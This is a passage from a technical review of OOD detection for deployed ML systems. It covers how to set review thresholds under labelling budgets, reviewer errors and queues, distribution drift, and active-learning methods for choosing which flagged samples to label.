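Both proofs assume correct labels. When ID inputs are far more common than OOD inputs, even a small rate of reviewer error can badly distort the estimate. Suppose reviewers in the running example wrongly call 1% of ID inputs OOD, and the threshold has a true miss rate of 5%. The 20% audit covers about 790 accepted ID inputs a day and produces about 8 false misses. Each has a weight of 5, so they count as 40 misses, compared with 10 real ones. Reviewers also mislabel about 58 flagged ID inputs as OOD, which brings the estimated number of OOD inputs to about 300. The estimated miss rate is then roughly 50/300, or 17%.

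This error makes the procedure too strict, and it might never accept more than a few inputs. The opposite mistake, overlooking an OOD input, is more dangerous. The OOD inputs that a detector accepts often resemble familiar inputs, so reviewers may overlook them too. The estimate is then too low, and the threshold rises too far. Yamada and colleagues suggest corrections from research on noisy labels but leave a guarantee for future work. A simpler precaution is to have a second reviewer check every audited case that the first calls OOD, about ten a day in this example. This would remove most false misses but would not find the OOD inputs that reviewers overlooked.

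### When the OOD inputs change

The proofs also assume that the OOD inputs keep coming from the same source. A new kind of OOD input can change the miss rate at a given threshold, which makes the old labels misleading. Changes in the ID inputs or in the share of OOD inputs do not affect this rate.

In one simulation, Vishwakarma and colleagues moved the OOD scores closer to the ID scores after 50,000 inputs. A threshold that had missed exactly 5% of OOD inputs would miss about 8% after the shift. Before the shift, reviewers and the audit had sampled from a stream containing about 10,000 OOD inputs from the old source. Even after another 10,000 from the new source, an estimate based on the whole history would put that threshold's miss rate at only 6.6%.

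A *sliding window* limits the estimate to the most recent confirmed OOD cases (5,000 or 10,000 in some tests). With smaller windows, the method detected the change sooner and adapted faster. But the window size limits how narrow the margin can get, so the threshold stays stricter than necessary even when nothing changes. The following figures apply the tuned margin to the running example, with δ = 20% and before allowing for the audit weights.

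| Window (confirmed OOD cases) | Time to fill it | Margin | Highest estimate allowed | False flags a day at that miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 5 days | 3.0 points | 2.0% | 7,300 |
| 5,000 | About 26 days | 1.4 points | 3.6% | 6,400 |
| No margin, for comparison | – | 0 | 5.0% | 5,850 |

The times assume that people review every flagged input. With 300 reviews a day they would be many times longer.

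A window still contains old cases for some time after a change, so the more cautious response is a *restart*. If the estimated miss rate minus the margin is above the tolerance, the operator concludes that the OOD inputs have changed, deletes the window and sends everything to people again. In the simulation, the miss rate and the share of ID inputs accepted both fell to zero at once, and the system then recovered gradually. A window of 10,000 cases worked best. With 5,000, the system detected the change earlier but could not get close to the best threshold afterwards. Without a window, it took longer to detect the change.

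In the running example, each restart would require another 17,700 full reviews, which would take 59 days. If the OOD inputs changed every two months, the system would almost never act on its own. A restart also doesn't prevent misses before the change is detected. Suppose a new disease brings 20 scans a day that all score as familiar. An audit of 20% finds about four of them a day, but an audit of 1% finds about one every five days, and the system accepts about 100 in that time.

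Such changes affect ASAT more because it has fitted its score to the earlier OOD inputs. When the source switched from Places365, a set of scene photographs, to the small object photographs of CIFAR-100, ASAT's miss rate exceeded the limit by more than the fixed-score method's did. The rate soon fell back below 5%, and ASAT again accepted more ID inputs. Switching from OOD inputs that were easy to distinguish to harder ones caused violations, but the reverse did not.

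Yamada and colleagues suggest restarting ASAT whenever a test detects a change, so that the guarantee applies separately to each stable period. They have not worked out the full theory, which would also have to cover the time between a change and its detection.

Adjusting the threshold is only one way to respond to a change. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that labels a random sample of recent inputs and calculates an always-valid upper bound on the model's error rate in that window. While the bound is within the tolerance, the system keeps operating and makes only corrections that need few resources. When the bound exceeds the tolerance, people take over the decisions, and the controller can request more labels, return to an earlier model or retrain. Minimum waiting times prevent it from repeating the more demanding steps too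 often. In tests with delayed labels, including one on medical images, the system almost never kept making decisions itself while its error rate was above the tolerance.

A high bound may mean only that there are too few labels, so the controller requests more when the margin is large compared with the remaining tolerance. The bound covers all errors together, so it can be low even when the miss rate is high. An operator who needs to limit misses still has to estimate that rate separately.

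## Setting the threshold from a labelling budget

To keep the miss rate at 5%, the system in the running example has to send about 6,040 inputs a day to reviewers who can handle 300. An operator who cannot hire more reviewers can instead choose the threshold that flags 300 inputs a day. Philipsen and Moeslund suggest this for less critical environments and for new systems.

### The quantile rule

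Suppose N inputs arrive each day and people can examine B of them. The operator sets the threshold at the (1 − B/N) quantile of recent scores, so that a fraction B/N of inputs score higher. With B = 300 and N = 10,000, this is the 97th percentile, a score of about 1.96. The calculation uses only scores, so it works before anyone has labelled any OOD inputs.

At a threshold of 1.96, the system flags about 243 ID inputs and 57 of the 200 OOD inputs. It misses the other 143, or 71%. The 95% default misses 60% but needs 571 reviews. About 10.6% of the inputs that score exactly 1.96 are OOD. If the model gets half of the OOD inputs it accepts wrong, as assumed earlier, this threshold is optimal under Chow's rule only if an error costs about 19 times as much as a review.

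The budget fixes how many inputs the reviewers receive, but not the error rate. If 400 of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, the threshold would rise to about 2.05 and the reviewers would still receive 300 inputs. The system would miss 296 OOD inputs a day, twice as many as before. The reviewers would find 104 OOD inputs instead of 57, so an operator who records these counts can notice the change.

### Error removed at a fixed review share

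The amount of error removed by reviewing a given share of inputs depends on the score used to rank them. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) measured this for a network that marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina, with pixels reviewed individually. One score came from running the network 30 times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the runs disagreed. The table gives the reduction in the error rate among accepted pixels.

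| Rule for choosing pixels | 5% reviewed | 10% reviewed | 30% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest disagreement | 8.2% | 14.7% | 28.1% |
| Disagreement, weighted towards borderline predictions | 21.4% | 38.6% | 57.3% |

A second score measured how much the prediction changed when the image was flipped or rotated. With the same weighting, it reduced the error rate by 43.2% at a 10% review share, almost three times as much as the weakest combination at the same share. A perfect ranking would have removed every error within that 10%, because the network was wrong on only about 6.4% of pixels.

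Maganti also tested a quantile rule that takes the same share of pixels from every image. Combined with the flip-and-rotate score, it did best at larger shares, with reductions of 61.3% at 20% and 75.4% at 30%. Such a rule uses reviews on easy images that contain few errors and may leave too few for hard ones. A daily quota has the same weakness, with too many reviews on quiet days and possibly too few on busy ones.

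With the disagreement score, the per-image rule reduced error by 45.6% on undistorted images, 7.9% with slight noise and blur, and 25.0% with stronger distortion. On photographs from two other collections, however, the ranking of errors was almost as good as on the original one. The results come from 20 test images and no human reviewers, and some are hard to reconcile. For example, the main results show a larger reduction at a 25% share (79.5%) than at a 30% share (75.4%).

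### Keeping to the budget on a live stream

The simplest way to stay within a labelling budget is to divide the number of labels requested by the number of inputs seen so far, and to stop requesting labels when the ratio reaches the budget. *Data-efficient Online Classification with Siamese Networks and Active Learning* (2020) points out that each new label changes this ratio less as inputs accumulate. Suppose the system in the running example had requested only 200 reviews a day for 100 days. It could send all 10,000 of the next day's inputs to the reviewers and still be below 3% overall.

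Counting over a sliding window of the last w inputs prevents this. The paper's method avoids storing the window by keeping a running estimate of the count. At each input, it multiplies the old estimate by (w − 1)/w and adds 1 if the system requests a label.

Under a hard cap, early inputs can still use up the whole budget. *Evolving Multi-Label Fuzzy Classifier* (Lughofer, 2022) therefore raises the selection thresholds as the budget runs out. *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* (2021) describes a threshold that moves by a small step after each decision, which spreads labelling requests more evenly over time. The method also multiplies the threshold by a random number that averages 1, so inputs on both sides of the cut-off have some chance of selection.

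A simple version of the step rule shows what such control can achieve. Let b be the budgeted share, s the step size, and f equal to 1 if the system flags the input and 0 otherwise. After each input,

new λ = λ + s × (f − b).

With b = 3%, a flag raises the threshold by 0.97s and an acceptance lowers it by 0.03s. Adding up the changes over any n inputs gives

number of flags = b × n + (rise in λ)/s.

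The excess over the budget therefore depends only on how far the threshold moves, for a given step size s. If s is 0.01 and a burst of unfamiliar inputs pushes the threshold up by 1, the reviewers receive 100 more inputs than planned, however long the burst lasts. A step size of 0.1 reduces the excess to 10, but each flag then moves the threshold by almost 0.1. Whether the system flags a borderline input then depends heavily on which inputs arrived just before it.

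The rule limits the workload during a burst by accepting more unfamiliar inputs. An operator should therefore treat a rising threshold as a warning, even when the reviewers are keeping up.

The labelling rate can vary over time. *Active learning for data streams* (2023), a survey, describes methods that raise the rate when a test detects a change in the data and later restore it. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) adds a period below the usual rate afterwards, so that the average stays the same. In the running example, five days at 600 reviews a day could be followed by ten days at 150, which keeps the average at 300, provided that the reviewers can work at twice their usual rate for five days.

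### Bursts, queues and late answers

Reviewers need spare capacity even when the average load is steady. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrival and review times, the average number of cases waiting or under review is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the load divided by the capacity. At 270 flags a day and a capacity of 300, that is 9 cases, and a case takes about 48 minutes on average to be answered if reviewing runs day and night. At 297 flags a day, the averages rise to 99 cases and 8 hours, and if the threshold is set to use the whole budget of 300, the queue keeps growing.

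Bursts are worse because they leave a backlog. Suppose reviewers can handle 300 cases a day and usually receive 270. Three days of 500 flags each would leave them 600 cases behind. At 30 extra cases a day, they would need 20 days to catch up.

Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this problem during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The power cut triggered many requests at once, which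 a queueing model with independent arrivals would not predict.

Standard theories of when to defer to a person assume a fixed cost per case and an immediate answer. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) replaces these assumptions with a review queue whose capacity changes over time. People see only the posts the algorithm selects, and their answers arrive late. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem for a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts.

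In this model, sending a question to an expert adds the price of the review and delays every question behind it in the queue. The best policy defers an answer only if its expected loss from error exceeds the review price plus the loss from the delay. As the queue grows, the loss from delay rises, so the policy defers fewer answers.

In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. An expert finishes a review in 35% of rounds. The policy would defer any answer less than 75% likely to be right if there were no queue, but with the queue this cut-off never exceeds about 69%, even when no questions are waiting.

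The system must also estimate how accurate the language model is at each level of confidence, but it gets labels only for questions it defers to the experts. If it used the average accuracy so far, a few lucky answers could make the estimate too high, and the system could stop deferring and never receive the labels that would correct it. Saketos and colleagues instead use a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so questions keep going to the experts until there is enough evidence. The random audit serves the same purpose for OOD thresholds.

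The tests used two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. On the medical questions, the model's confidence was a poor predictor of its accuracy, and a policy that assumed the confidence was accurate had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best learning policy. The same policy was competitive on the mathematics problems. Policies that ignored the queue generally did much worse when experts were slow, but not when experts answered immediately.

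The experts in these simulations are always right. The system can only ask an expert or give the language model's answer, so when the queue is full, it has to give the model's answer, however doubtful. A critical system needs some other action for that case.

Late labels are also less useful for training. Many methods for data that changes over time train only on a recent window. If the window covers five days and the labelling backlog is six days long, every sample has left the window by the time its label arrives.

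### Protecting a decision and improving the detector

Reviewing an input can correct the system's decision on it or supply a label that improves later decisions. A review meant to correct the decision must be finished before the system acts, but a label meant to improve the detector can come later. The most useful input to label for that purpose may be one whose own outcome hardly matters.

For protection, the riskiest input is not always the best one to review. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank machine-written answers by

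risk of error × chance that a reviewer can fix it × severity / cost of the review.

The test used 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. At least 60% of the 360 wrong answers therefore had to go unreviewed. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% unreviewed, close to that minimum. But many of the errors it selected had no clear correction, so 88.1% of all wrong answers remained uncorrected, compared with 71.6% under the combined ranking.

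The gain came from easily corrected errors such as wrong numbers. The combined ranking never selected answers that overstated the scope of a finding, and it left more severity-weighted error unreviewed than ranking by risk did. Park and colleagues defined in advance which errors were correctable and did not test human reviewers. In OOD detection, a flag can be useful even if the reviewer doesn't find the right answer, because withholding the action may already prevent the harm.

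*Active Cost-aware Labeling of Streaming Data* (2023) proposes improving a model by labelling an input when the model's uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises with the cost of a label and falls with the number of inputs that arrive. A label helps with many later predictions, so it can be worth requesting even when the current prediction is fairly safe. Which samples to add to the training set also depends on other factors, such as whether they duplicate one another.

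CHILD, the medical system by Ye and colleagues, also uses labels to improve a detector, and it does not query the most unfamiliar images. Converted to unfamiliarity scores, its selection rule works as follows:

1. Collect the scores of all images received so far.
2. Find the cut that best divides them into a low and a high group. Otsu's method does this by maximising the share below the cut times the share above it times the squared difference between the two group means.
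3. Measure the distance from the 99th percentile of the scores to the highest score.
4. Request a review if a new image lies below the cut by no more than this distance and the budget allows it.

The method checks images below the threshold, which are classed as familiar, because accepting an OOD image is the most serious error. The table shows the miss rate at the 95% default with at most 5% of images reviewed.

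| Image collection | No reviews | Random selection, simple adjustment | CHILD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC-4 (skin) | 85.37% | 83.98% | 67.74% |
| Skin-40 (skin) | 75.72% | 75.10% | 73.73% |
| NCT-CRC (bowel tissue) | 51.31% | 44.16% | 22.36% |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 78.13% | 80.77% | 77.24% |
| Average | 72.63% | 71.00% | 60.26% |

Nearly all the improvement came from two of the four collections. The comparison with random selection also exaggerates the value of querying near the boundary, because CHILD makes an additional, stronger adjustment when a new image closely resembles a reviewed one. When Ye and colleagues combined random selection with both adjustments, the average miss rate was 62.52%, only about two points higher than CHILD's. Most of the gain therefore came from how the system used the labels rather than which images it chose. Boundary selection was still steadier, since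 random selection with both adjustments raised the miss rate on Skin-40 to 82.03%.

Reviewing more images would have added little. In tests of different budgets on ISIC-4, AUROC levelled off at a budget of about 1% of images, and budgets above 5% brought only marginal gains because the additional labels were increasingly redundant.

The rule may also fail when OOD inputs are rare. In the running example, only 2% of inputs are OOD, so the scores form a single peak, and Otsu's method would place the cut near 0, in the middle of the ID scores. Reviewers would find about one OOD input among 300 inputs from the interval below that cut, compared with 57 among the 300 highest scores. CHILD's 5% also excludes the images the detector flags, so a hospital would need more physicians or another way to handle them.

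### Reviewers as part of the system

A budget of 300 inputs corresponds to a fixed amount of reviewing time only if every input takes equally long to label. Suppose a familiar scan takes one minute and an unfamiliar one takes five. The reviewers then need about 530 minutes for their 243 ID and 57 OOD inputs. If the number of incoming OOD inputs doubles, the quantile rule still sends them 300 inputs, but the work takes about 715 minutes. A budget set in minutes would account for this increase.

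Reviewers also overlook things. If they fail to recognise a share h of the OOD inputs they receive, and the detector misses a share m, the miss rate of the whole system is

m + (1 − m) × h.

With m = 5% and h = 30%, the total is 33.5%. No threshold can bring the total below h, so the whole system cannot meet a 5% limit if reviewers overlook more than 5%.

Psychologists have measured such errors in visual search, where people look for a target in an image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss at least 40% of targets when targets appear in at most 10% of images. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%.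 An experiment in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rare targets can also slow people down.

Deciding whether a whole scan shows an unknown disease is a different task from finding a knife in a bag, so these figures may not carry over. But the direction of the effect matters when choosing a threshold, because a stricter limit on the detector's misses makes OOD inputs rarer in the review queue, and reviewers may then overlook more of them. In the running example, 19% of the flagged inputs are OOD at a threshold of 1.96, but only 3% are at −0.245.

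The problem is worst in the random audit, where overlooked cases can also cause the threshold to be set too high. At a threshold of −0.245, only about 0.25% of accepted inputs are OOD. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a similar rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women for breast screening in North America.

Researchers have had little success in reducing the effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls stubborn. One earlier study tested seven measures, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, inserting known test cases did no better than having two people read each image.

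Double reading halves the number of inputs that a fixed budget can cover. In the running example, coverage falls from 300 inputs a day to 150, so the threshold has to rise to about 2.28, and the reviewed inputs contain 38 OOD cases instead of 57. If each reader independently misses 30% of these cases and either reader's recognition is enough, double reading finds about 35 of them, while single reading finds 40. Double reading every reviewed input finds more only if a single reader misses over half the cases. Double reading may be more useful in the audit, where a missed case distorts the estimate as well as the decision.

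### When the tolerance needs more reviews than the budget allows

In the running example, the tolerable error gives a threshold of −0.245 and the labelling budget gives 1.96. Any threshold between them breaks both limits. Raising the threshold to suit the reviewers would not make the missed cases less harmful, so if the tolerance is a safety limit, something else has to change.

The system can withhold its answer without sending the input to a reviewer. In a hospital, the scan would then go through the process used before the system was introduced. The operator should check that this process can handle the roughly 5,740 flagged inputs a day that reviewers cannot examine, because it may rely on the same doctors who act as reviewers.

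Some systems cannot decline to answer, so a safe action has to replace the model's decision until a person is available. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that during the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. An action that is safe for one car may not be safe for hundreds at once, since stationary cars can block roads that emergency services need. The operator should therefore plan the fallback for the largest likely burst.

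Narrowing the system's use helps if it removes the source of the OOD inputs. In the running example, a tolerance of 0.05 harms a day allows about ten missed OOD inputs. The system could stay below that within the 300 reviews if it received about 14 OOD inputs a day instead of 200. A hospital might achieve this by excluding the departments or scanners that produce most of the unfamiliar scans. The miss rate would still be about 68%, so narrowing the system's use can meet a limit on harm but not a limit on the miss rate.

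Adding reviewers would mean employing about 20 times as many in this example. That may be possible during a trial with few inputs, but it is seldom possible at full scale.

A better detector reduces both the misses and the reviews. The next table changes only the mean score of the OOD inputs.

| Mean OOD score | AUROC | Reviews a day for a 5% miss rate | Miss rate with 300 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
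| 1.4 | 84% | 6,040 | 71% |
| 2 | 92% | 3,730 | 52% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 1,050 | 21% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 281 | 4.3% |

With a mean of 4, the threshold for a 5% miss rate is 2.355. The system flags 190 OOD inputs and only 91 ID inputs, so the 281 reviews fit within the budget.

The better detector is also harder to check. The operator can use the remaining 19 reviews to audit a random sample of the 9,719 accepted inputs, but only ten of these inputs are OOD. The operator would find about one miss every 50 days, and would need years to notice a moderate rise in the miss rate among the accepted inputs.

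### Separate thresholds for action and labelling

A single threshold determines both whether the model may act and whether a person reviews the input. These decisions depend on different quantities, so the operator can set a threshold for each. The error tolerance determines the *action threshold*, above which the system does not act on its own prediction, and the labelling budget determines the *labelling threshold*, above which the system requests a review. In the original running example, this gives three bands.

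| Score | What happens | ID inputs a day | OOD inputs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to −0.245 | The model acts | 3,952 | 10 |
| −0.245 to 1.96 | The fallback applies, without review | 5,605 | 133 |
| Above 1.96 | The fallback applies until a person has reviewed the input | 243 | 57 |

The model acts on 10 OOD inputs a day, compared with 143 under a single threshold of 1.96, but 5,738 inputs a day get the fallback and no review. With a single threshold of −0.245, the same number would join a queue each day that the reviewers could never clear, and which inputs they saw would depend on the order of arrival.

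Separate thresholds also prevent a shortage of reviewers from making the system less safe. If half of the reviewers are ill, the labelling threshold rises and more inputs get the fallback, but the model does not act on any additional OOD inputs. With the quantile rule alone, the system would accept the inputs that the remaining reviewers could not examine.

The labelling threshold can also be lower than the action threshold, as in Philipsen and Moeslund's plots, where people label some samples that the robot has already acted on. Simulations of atoms also use two thresholds. With the better detector in the running example, the 19 spare reviews could go to inputs just below the action threshold, between about 2.29 and 2.355. Reviewers would find about 1.3 misses a day there, far more than in a random audit, but this targeted labelling cannot replace the audit.

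Estimating the miss rate at the action threshold requires random samples from both bands that reviewers do not routinely see. The middle band's 133 OOD inputs count towards the miss rate's denominator. Suppose the operator keeps 200 reviews for the highest scores and selects 50 inputs at random from each of the other two bands. The operator would weight each sampled input by the inverse of its selection probability. Reviewers would find about one OOD input a day in the middle band, but only about one every eight days among the inputs the model had acted on.

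## Which flagged samples to label and add

Of the 300 flagged inputs that people review each day in the running example, 57 are OOD. Even an OOD input may not be worth adding to the training set, because the model may learn nothing from it or learn something wrong. A full label can also take a long time, for example when a slaughterhouse worker has to demonstrate the correct cut. The operator therefore has to decide which flagged samples to label fully and which of those to add to the training set.

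### What reviewers find among the flagged samples

| Flagged sample | Label | Add to the model's training set? | Use to train the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate of another flagged sample | Same as the sample it resembles | A few from each group | A few from each group |
| Sensor fault | "Fault" | No | Yes, as OOD |
| Outside the system's task | "Outside the task" | No | Yes, as OOD |
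| New class | Name of the new class | Only if the operator wants the system to handle it and has enough examples | Yes, as OOD until the class is added |
| Familiar class under new conditions | The familiar class | Yes | Yes, as ID once the model handles it |
| Ordinary ID input, flagged by mistake | The familiar class | Optional | Yes, as ID |

If one farm sends 50 unusually large carcasses, the detector may flag all 50, but training on three of them will probably improve the model almost as much as training on all of them. The other 47 still count in any estimate of the miss rate or false-flag rate, because they are part of what the system receives.

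A sample with a sensor fault should be labelled only if the data still contain the right answer. If a scanner loses one row of points and a person can still see in the scan where to cut, the sample is a familiar carcass under new conditions and should get a normal label. If half the carcass is missing from the scan, a worker could still demonstrate a cut by looking at the real carcass, but that label would do more harm than good because the model would have to learn an answer that its input does not determine.

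Whether a sample is outside the task or belongs to a new class depends on the operator's plans. An Alzheimer's scan is outside the task of a tumour classifier unless the hospital also wants the classifier to recognise Alzheimer's disease. Reviewers should record the diagnosis in either case. If they only label the scan "OOD" and the plans change, someone will have to examine it again.

Flagged samples that show a known class under new conditions, such as grainy scans of known diseases, can usually go straight into the training set. In *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, Bai, Du and colleagues (2024) have a person label each selected image as one of the known classes or as none of them. They train the classifier on the images with a known class together with the original data, and use the others to train only the detector.

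### Greedy k-centre selection

Active learning is the study of which unlabelled samples people should label to improve a model as much as possible with a limited number of labels. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, choose samples by distance alone. They want to leave no unlabelled sample far from a labelled one, which is known as the k-centre problem. A greedy method solves it approximately:

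1. Measure the distance from each candidate to the nearest labelled sample.
2. Select the candidate with the largest distance.
3. Count it as labelled and recompute the distances.
4. Repeat until the budget is used up.

The largest distance that remains is at most twice the smallest that any selection of the same size could achieve.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a single value describes each slaughterhouse scan, and the training samples fill the range from 0 to 10. The detector flags seven scans because they are more than 1.5 away from the nearest training sample. The table shows each scan's distance to the nearest labelled sample as scans are selected.

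| Flagged scan | Position | At the start | After one selection | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken scan | 19.0 | 9.0 | Selected | – | – |
| Worker's glove | −6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Selected | – |
| Very large carcass | 13.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Selected |
| Large carcass C | 12.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Large carcass B | 12.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Large carcass A | 12.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
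| Small carcass | −1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The fourth selection is the small carcass, although it initially had the lowest score. Once the very large carcass counts as labelled, the three large ones are no longer far from the labelled data. Labelling every carcass above the threshold would take seven labels, three of them for nearly identical carcasses. Labelling the four highest-scoring carcasses would include carcass C and leave out the small one.

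But k-centre selection labels the broken scan and the glove first, because it tries to minimise δ, the largest distance from any sample to its nearest labelled one. A single useless sample can therefore determine δ. In the example, labelling all five carcasses leaves δ at 5.5, whereas labelling only the broken scan and the glove reduces it to 3.5. This aim comes from a bound that Sener and Savarese prove, in which the average loss over the whole pool is at most a constant times δ, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. The proof assumes that the model fits the labelled samples perfectly and that both the loss and the class probabilities change smoothly with the input.

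Sener and Savarese recognise this weakness. Their slower search improves on the greedy result and can leave a fixed number of outliers uncovered. In their experiments, they allowed one outlier per 10,000 unlabelled samples, which is far too few for a stream in which 2% of inputs are OOD. Allowing more could exclude the broken scan and the glove, but also the only scan of a new disease.

A quick human check is safer. Reviewers first mark faults and samples outside the task, and the algorithm then selects from the rest. In the example, it would select the very large carcass, the small one and carcass A. B and C would then be within 0.2 of a labelled sample.

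Even without junk, k-centre selection doesn't always work. Sener and Savarese found that it beat random selection and every other method they tried on three sets of small images, including CIFAR-10. But when Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022) selected from the CIFAR-10 training images in *Forgetful Active Learning With Switch Events*, it did worse than random selection with all three networks they used, on all three test sets. They suggest that a network trained on few labels does not yet have a reliable internal representation, so distances measured in it are misleading. Their networks also differed from Sener and Savarese's and were pretrained, which may explain part of the disagreement.

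### Staying within the task or finding new classes

Many other active-learning methods select the samples the classifier is least sure about, and these often include OOD samples. In *Pareto Optimization for Active Learning under Out-of-Distribution Data Scenarios*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2022) show on a small synthetic dataset that avoiding OOD samples can conflict with choosing informative ones. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes. Selecting the samples with the highest entropy used labels on OOD samples until none of the 210 were left, and the classifier did worse than with random selection. Selecting the samples closest to the labelled data avoided the OOD samples, but the selected samples were easy and taught the classifier little.

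Zhan and colleagues object to the compromise of removing everything above an OOD threshold and then selecting the most uncertain of the remaining samples, because the result depends too heavily on the threshold. A threshold that is too high lets through OOD samples, which then rank first because they are uncertain, while one that is too low leaves only samples similar to the training data. A weighted sum of uncertainty and familiarity has a similar problem, because nobody knows the right weight in advance and trying several uses up labels.

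Their method, POAL, compares whole batches instead. It generates many random batches of a fixed size and, for each one, sums the samples' entropy and, separately, the confidence that they are ID. It discards a batch if another is at least as high on both totals and higher on one. For example, a batch with totals of 6 and 5 rules out one with 5 and 4, but neither it nor a batch with 8 and 3 rules out the other. Once new random batches hardly change which ones remain, POAL selects the remaining batch that shares the most samples with the others.

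Zhan and colleagues tested POAL on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, treating 40% or 60% of the classes as OOD. POAL reached higher accuracy than plain entropy, the threshold method and the weighted sums. They ran each of these experiments only three times, and they acknowledge that their familiarity score works well only when ID and OOD samples are clearly separated.

Schmidt, Schenk and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Approach Towards Active Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a single score for both tasks. They divide a sample's distance to the nearest training sample of its predicted class by its distance to the nearest training sample of any other class. The ratio is close to 1 both for a sample midway between two classes, which may be worth labelling, and for a sample far from all the training data, such as a broken one. Distances of 9 and 10, for example, give the same ratio as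 distances of 0.9 and 1. The ratio alone therefore cannot separate the two kinds. For label selection, Schmidt and colleagues assume that the unlabelled samples come from the same distribution as the training data, so their method need not resolve the conflict that POAL addresses.

POAL suits an operator whose task is fixed, because it treats labels on samples outside the known classes as wasted and never adds those samples to the training set. A hospital that wants its classifier to recognise more diseases needs to label such samples and add them. *Deep Active Learning in the Open World* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses OOD scores to look for new classes.

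They first trained a classifier on three classes of CIFAR-100 and looked at the unlabelled images with the highest OOD scores. Most came from only a few of the unknown classes, so labelling the highest scores would have left many classes undiscovered. Their method, ALOE, works in rounds:

1. Train the classifier on the samples labelled so far.
2. Group all unlabelled samples into clusters of similar ones, with at least twice as many clusters as there are labels to spend in this round.
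3. For each cluster, calculate the share of samples above the 95% default threshold.
4. Take the clusters with the highest shares, and label the sample with the highest OOD score in each.

The next table shows results on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes are much rarer than others. The classifier started with labelled examples of ten classes. Accuracy is an average over all 1,000 classes, and an undiscovered class counts as zero.

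| Selection method | 3,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 51.7% | 61.7% |
| GALAXY, a method for unequal class sizes | 43.8% | 63.1% |
| Random | 39.1% | 54.1% |
| K-centre | 35.1% | 52.5% |

ALOE was well ahead at 3,000 labels, but GALAXY overtook it after most classes had been found. K-centre selection again did worse than random selection here, though it did better on the study's two other image collections.

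Xie and colleagues conclude that finding new classes and learning known ones compete for the same labels. An operator cannot easily tell when to switch, because nobody knows how many classes remain undiscovered. They suggest, but have not tested, alternating between the two by finding all classes above a certain size, learning them, and then looking for smaller ones.

They also tested a reversed version of ALOE, which first removed everything below the threshold and then clustered only the remainder. This worked less well, probably because the threshold had already excluded many classes. A team that selects only from its flagged samples follows the same order, so it may miss new classes whose samples mostly score below the threshold. The random audit can find some of these classes.

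### Labelling the highest or the most ambiguous scores

In their human-feedback study, Bai, Du and colleagues measured how much additional labels help. They used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and an unlabelled pool of 40% ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 50% noisy CIFAR-10 images and 10% texture images, which were the OOD class. To score each image, they computed its gradient, which describes how training on the image would change the classifier's parameters. They subtracted the average gradient of the original training data and measured how far the result extends in the direction in which the pool's gradients vary most. They then labelled the images with the highest scores.

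| Labels | Miss rate at the 95% default | Accuracy on noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.16% | 86.62% |
| 500 | 7.50% | 89.96% |
| 1,000 | 4.91% | 90.31% |
| 2,000 | 3.60% | 91.09% |

The first few hundred labels brought most of the improvement. With 1,000 labels chosen at random, the miss rate was 9.45%, about twice the rate with the gradient score. When Bai and colleagues selected images by the energy score, it was 10.89%, so a score used to detect OOD inputs can be worse than random selection for choosing which images to label. SCONE, an earlier method that learned from the same kind of pool without human labels, had a miss rate of 37.15%. SCONE and Bai and colleagues' method differ in more than the labels, but the comparison suggests that having labels mattered more than how the researchers chose them. The 2026 medical experiments with CHILD also suggested this.

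Random selection had an advantage here because one in ten images in the pool was OOD. Its 1,000 labels included about 100 textures, but would include only about 20 at the running example's share of 2%. The test textures also came from the same collection as the labelled ones, so these miss rates do not apply to a new kind of OOD image.

With only 100 labels, the miss rate depended heavily on which part of the score range the samples came from. The 100 samples with the highest scores were 43 textures and 57 noisy images, and using them gave a miss rate of 22.16%. The 100 samples nearest the 95% default threshold included only 6 textures and gave a miss rate of 41.72%.

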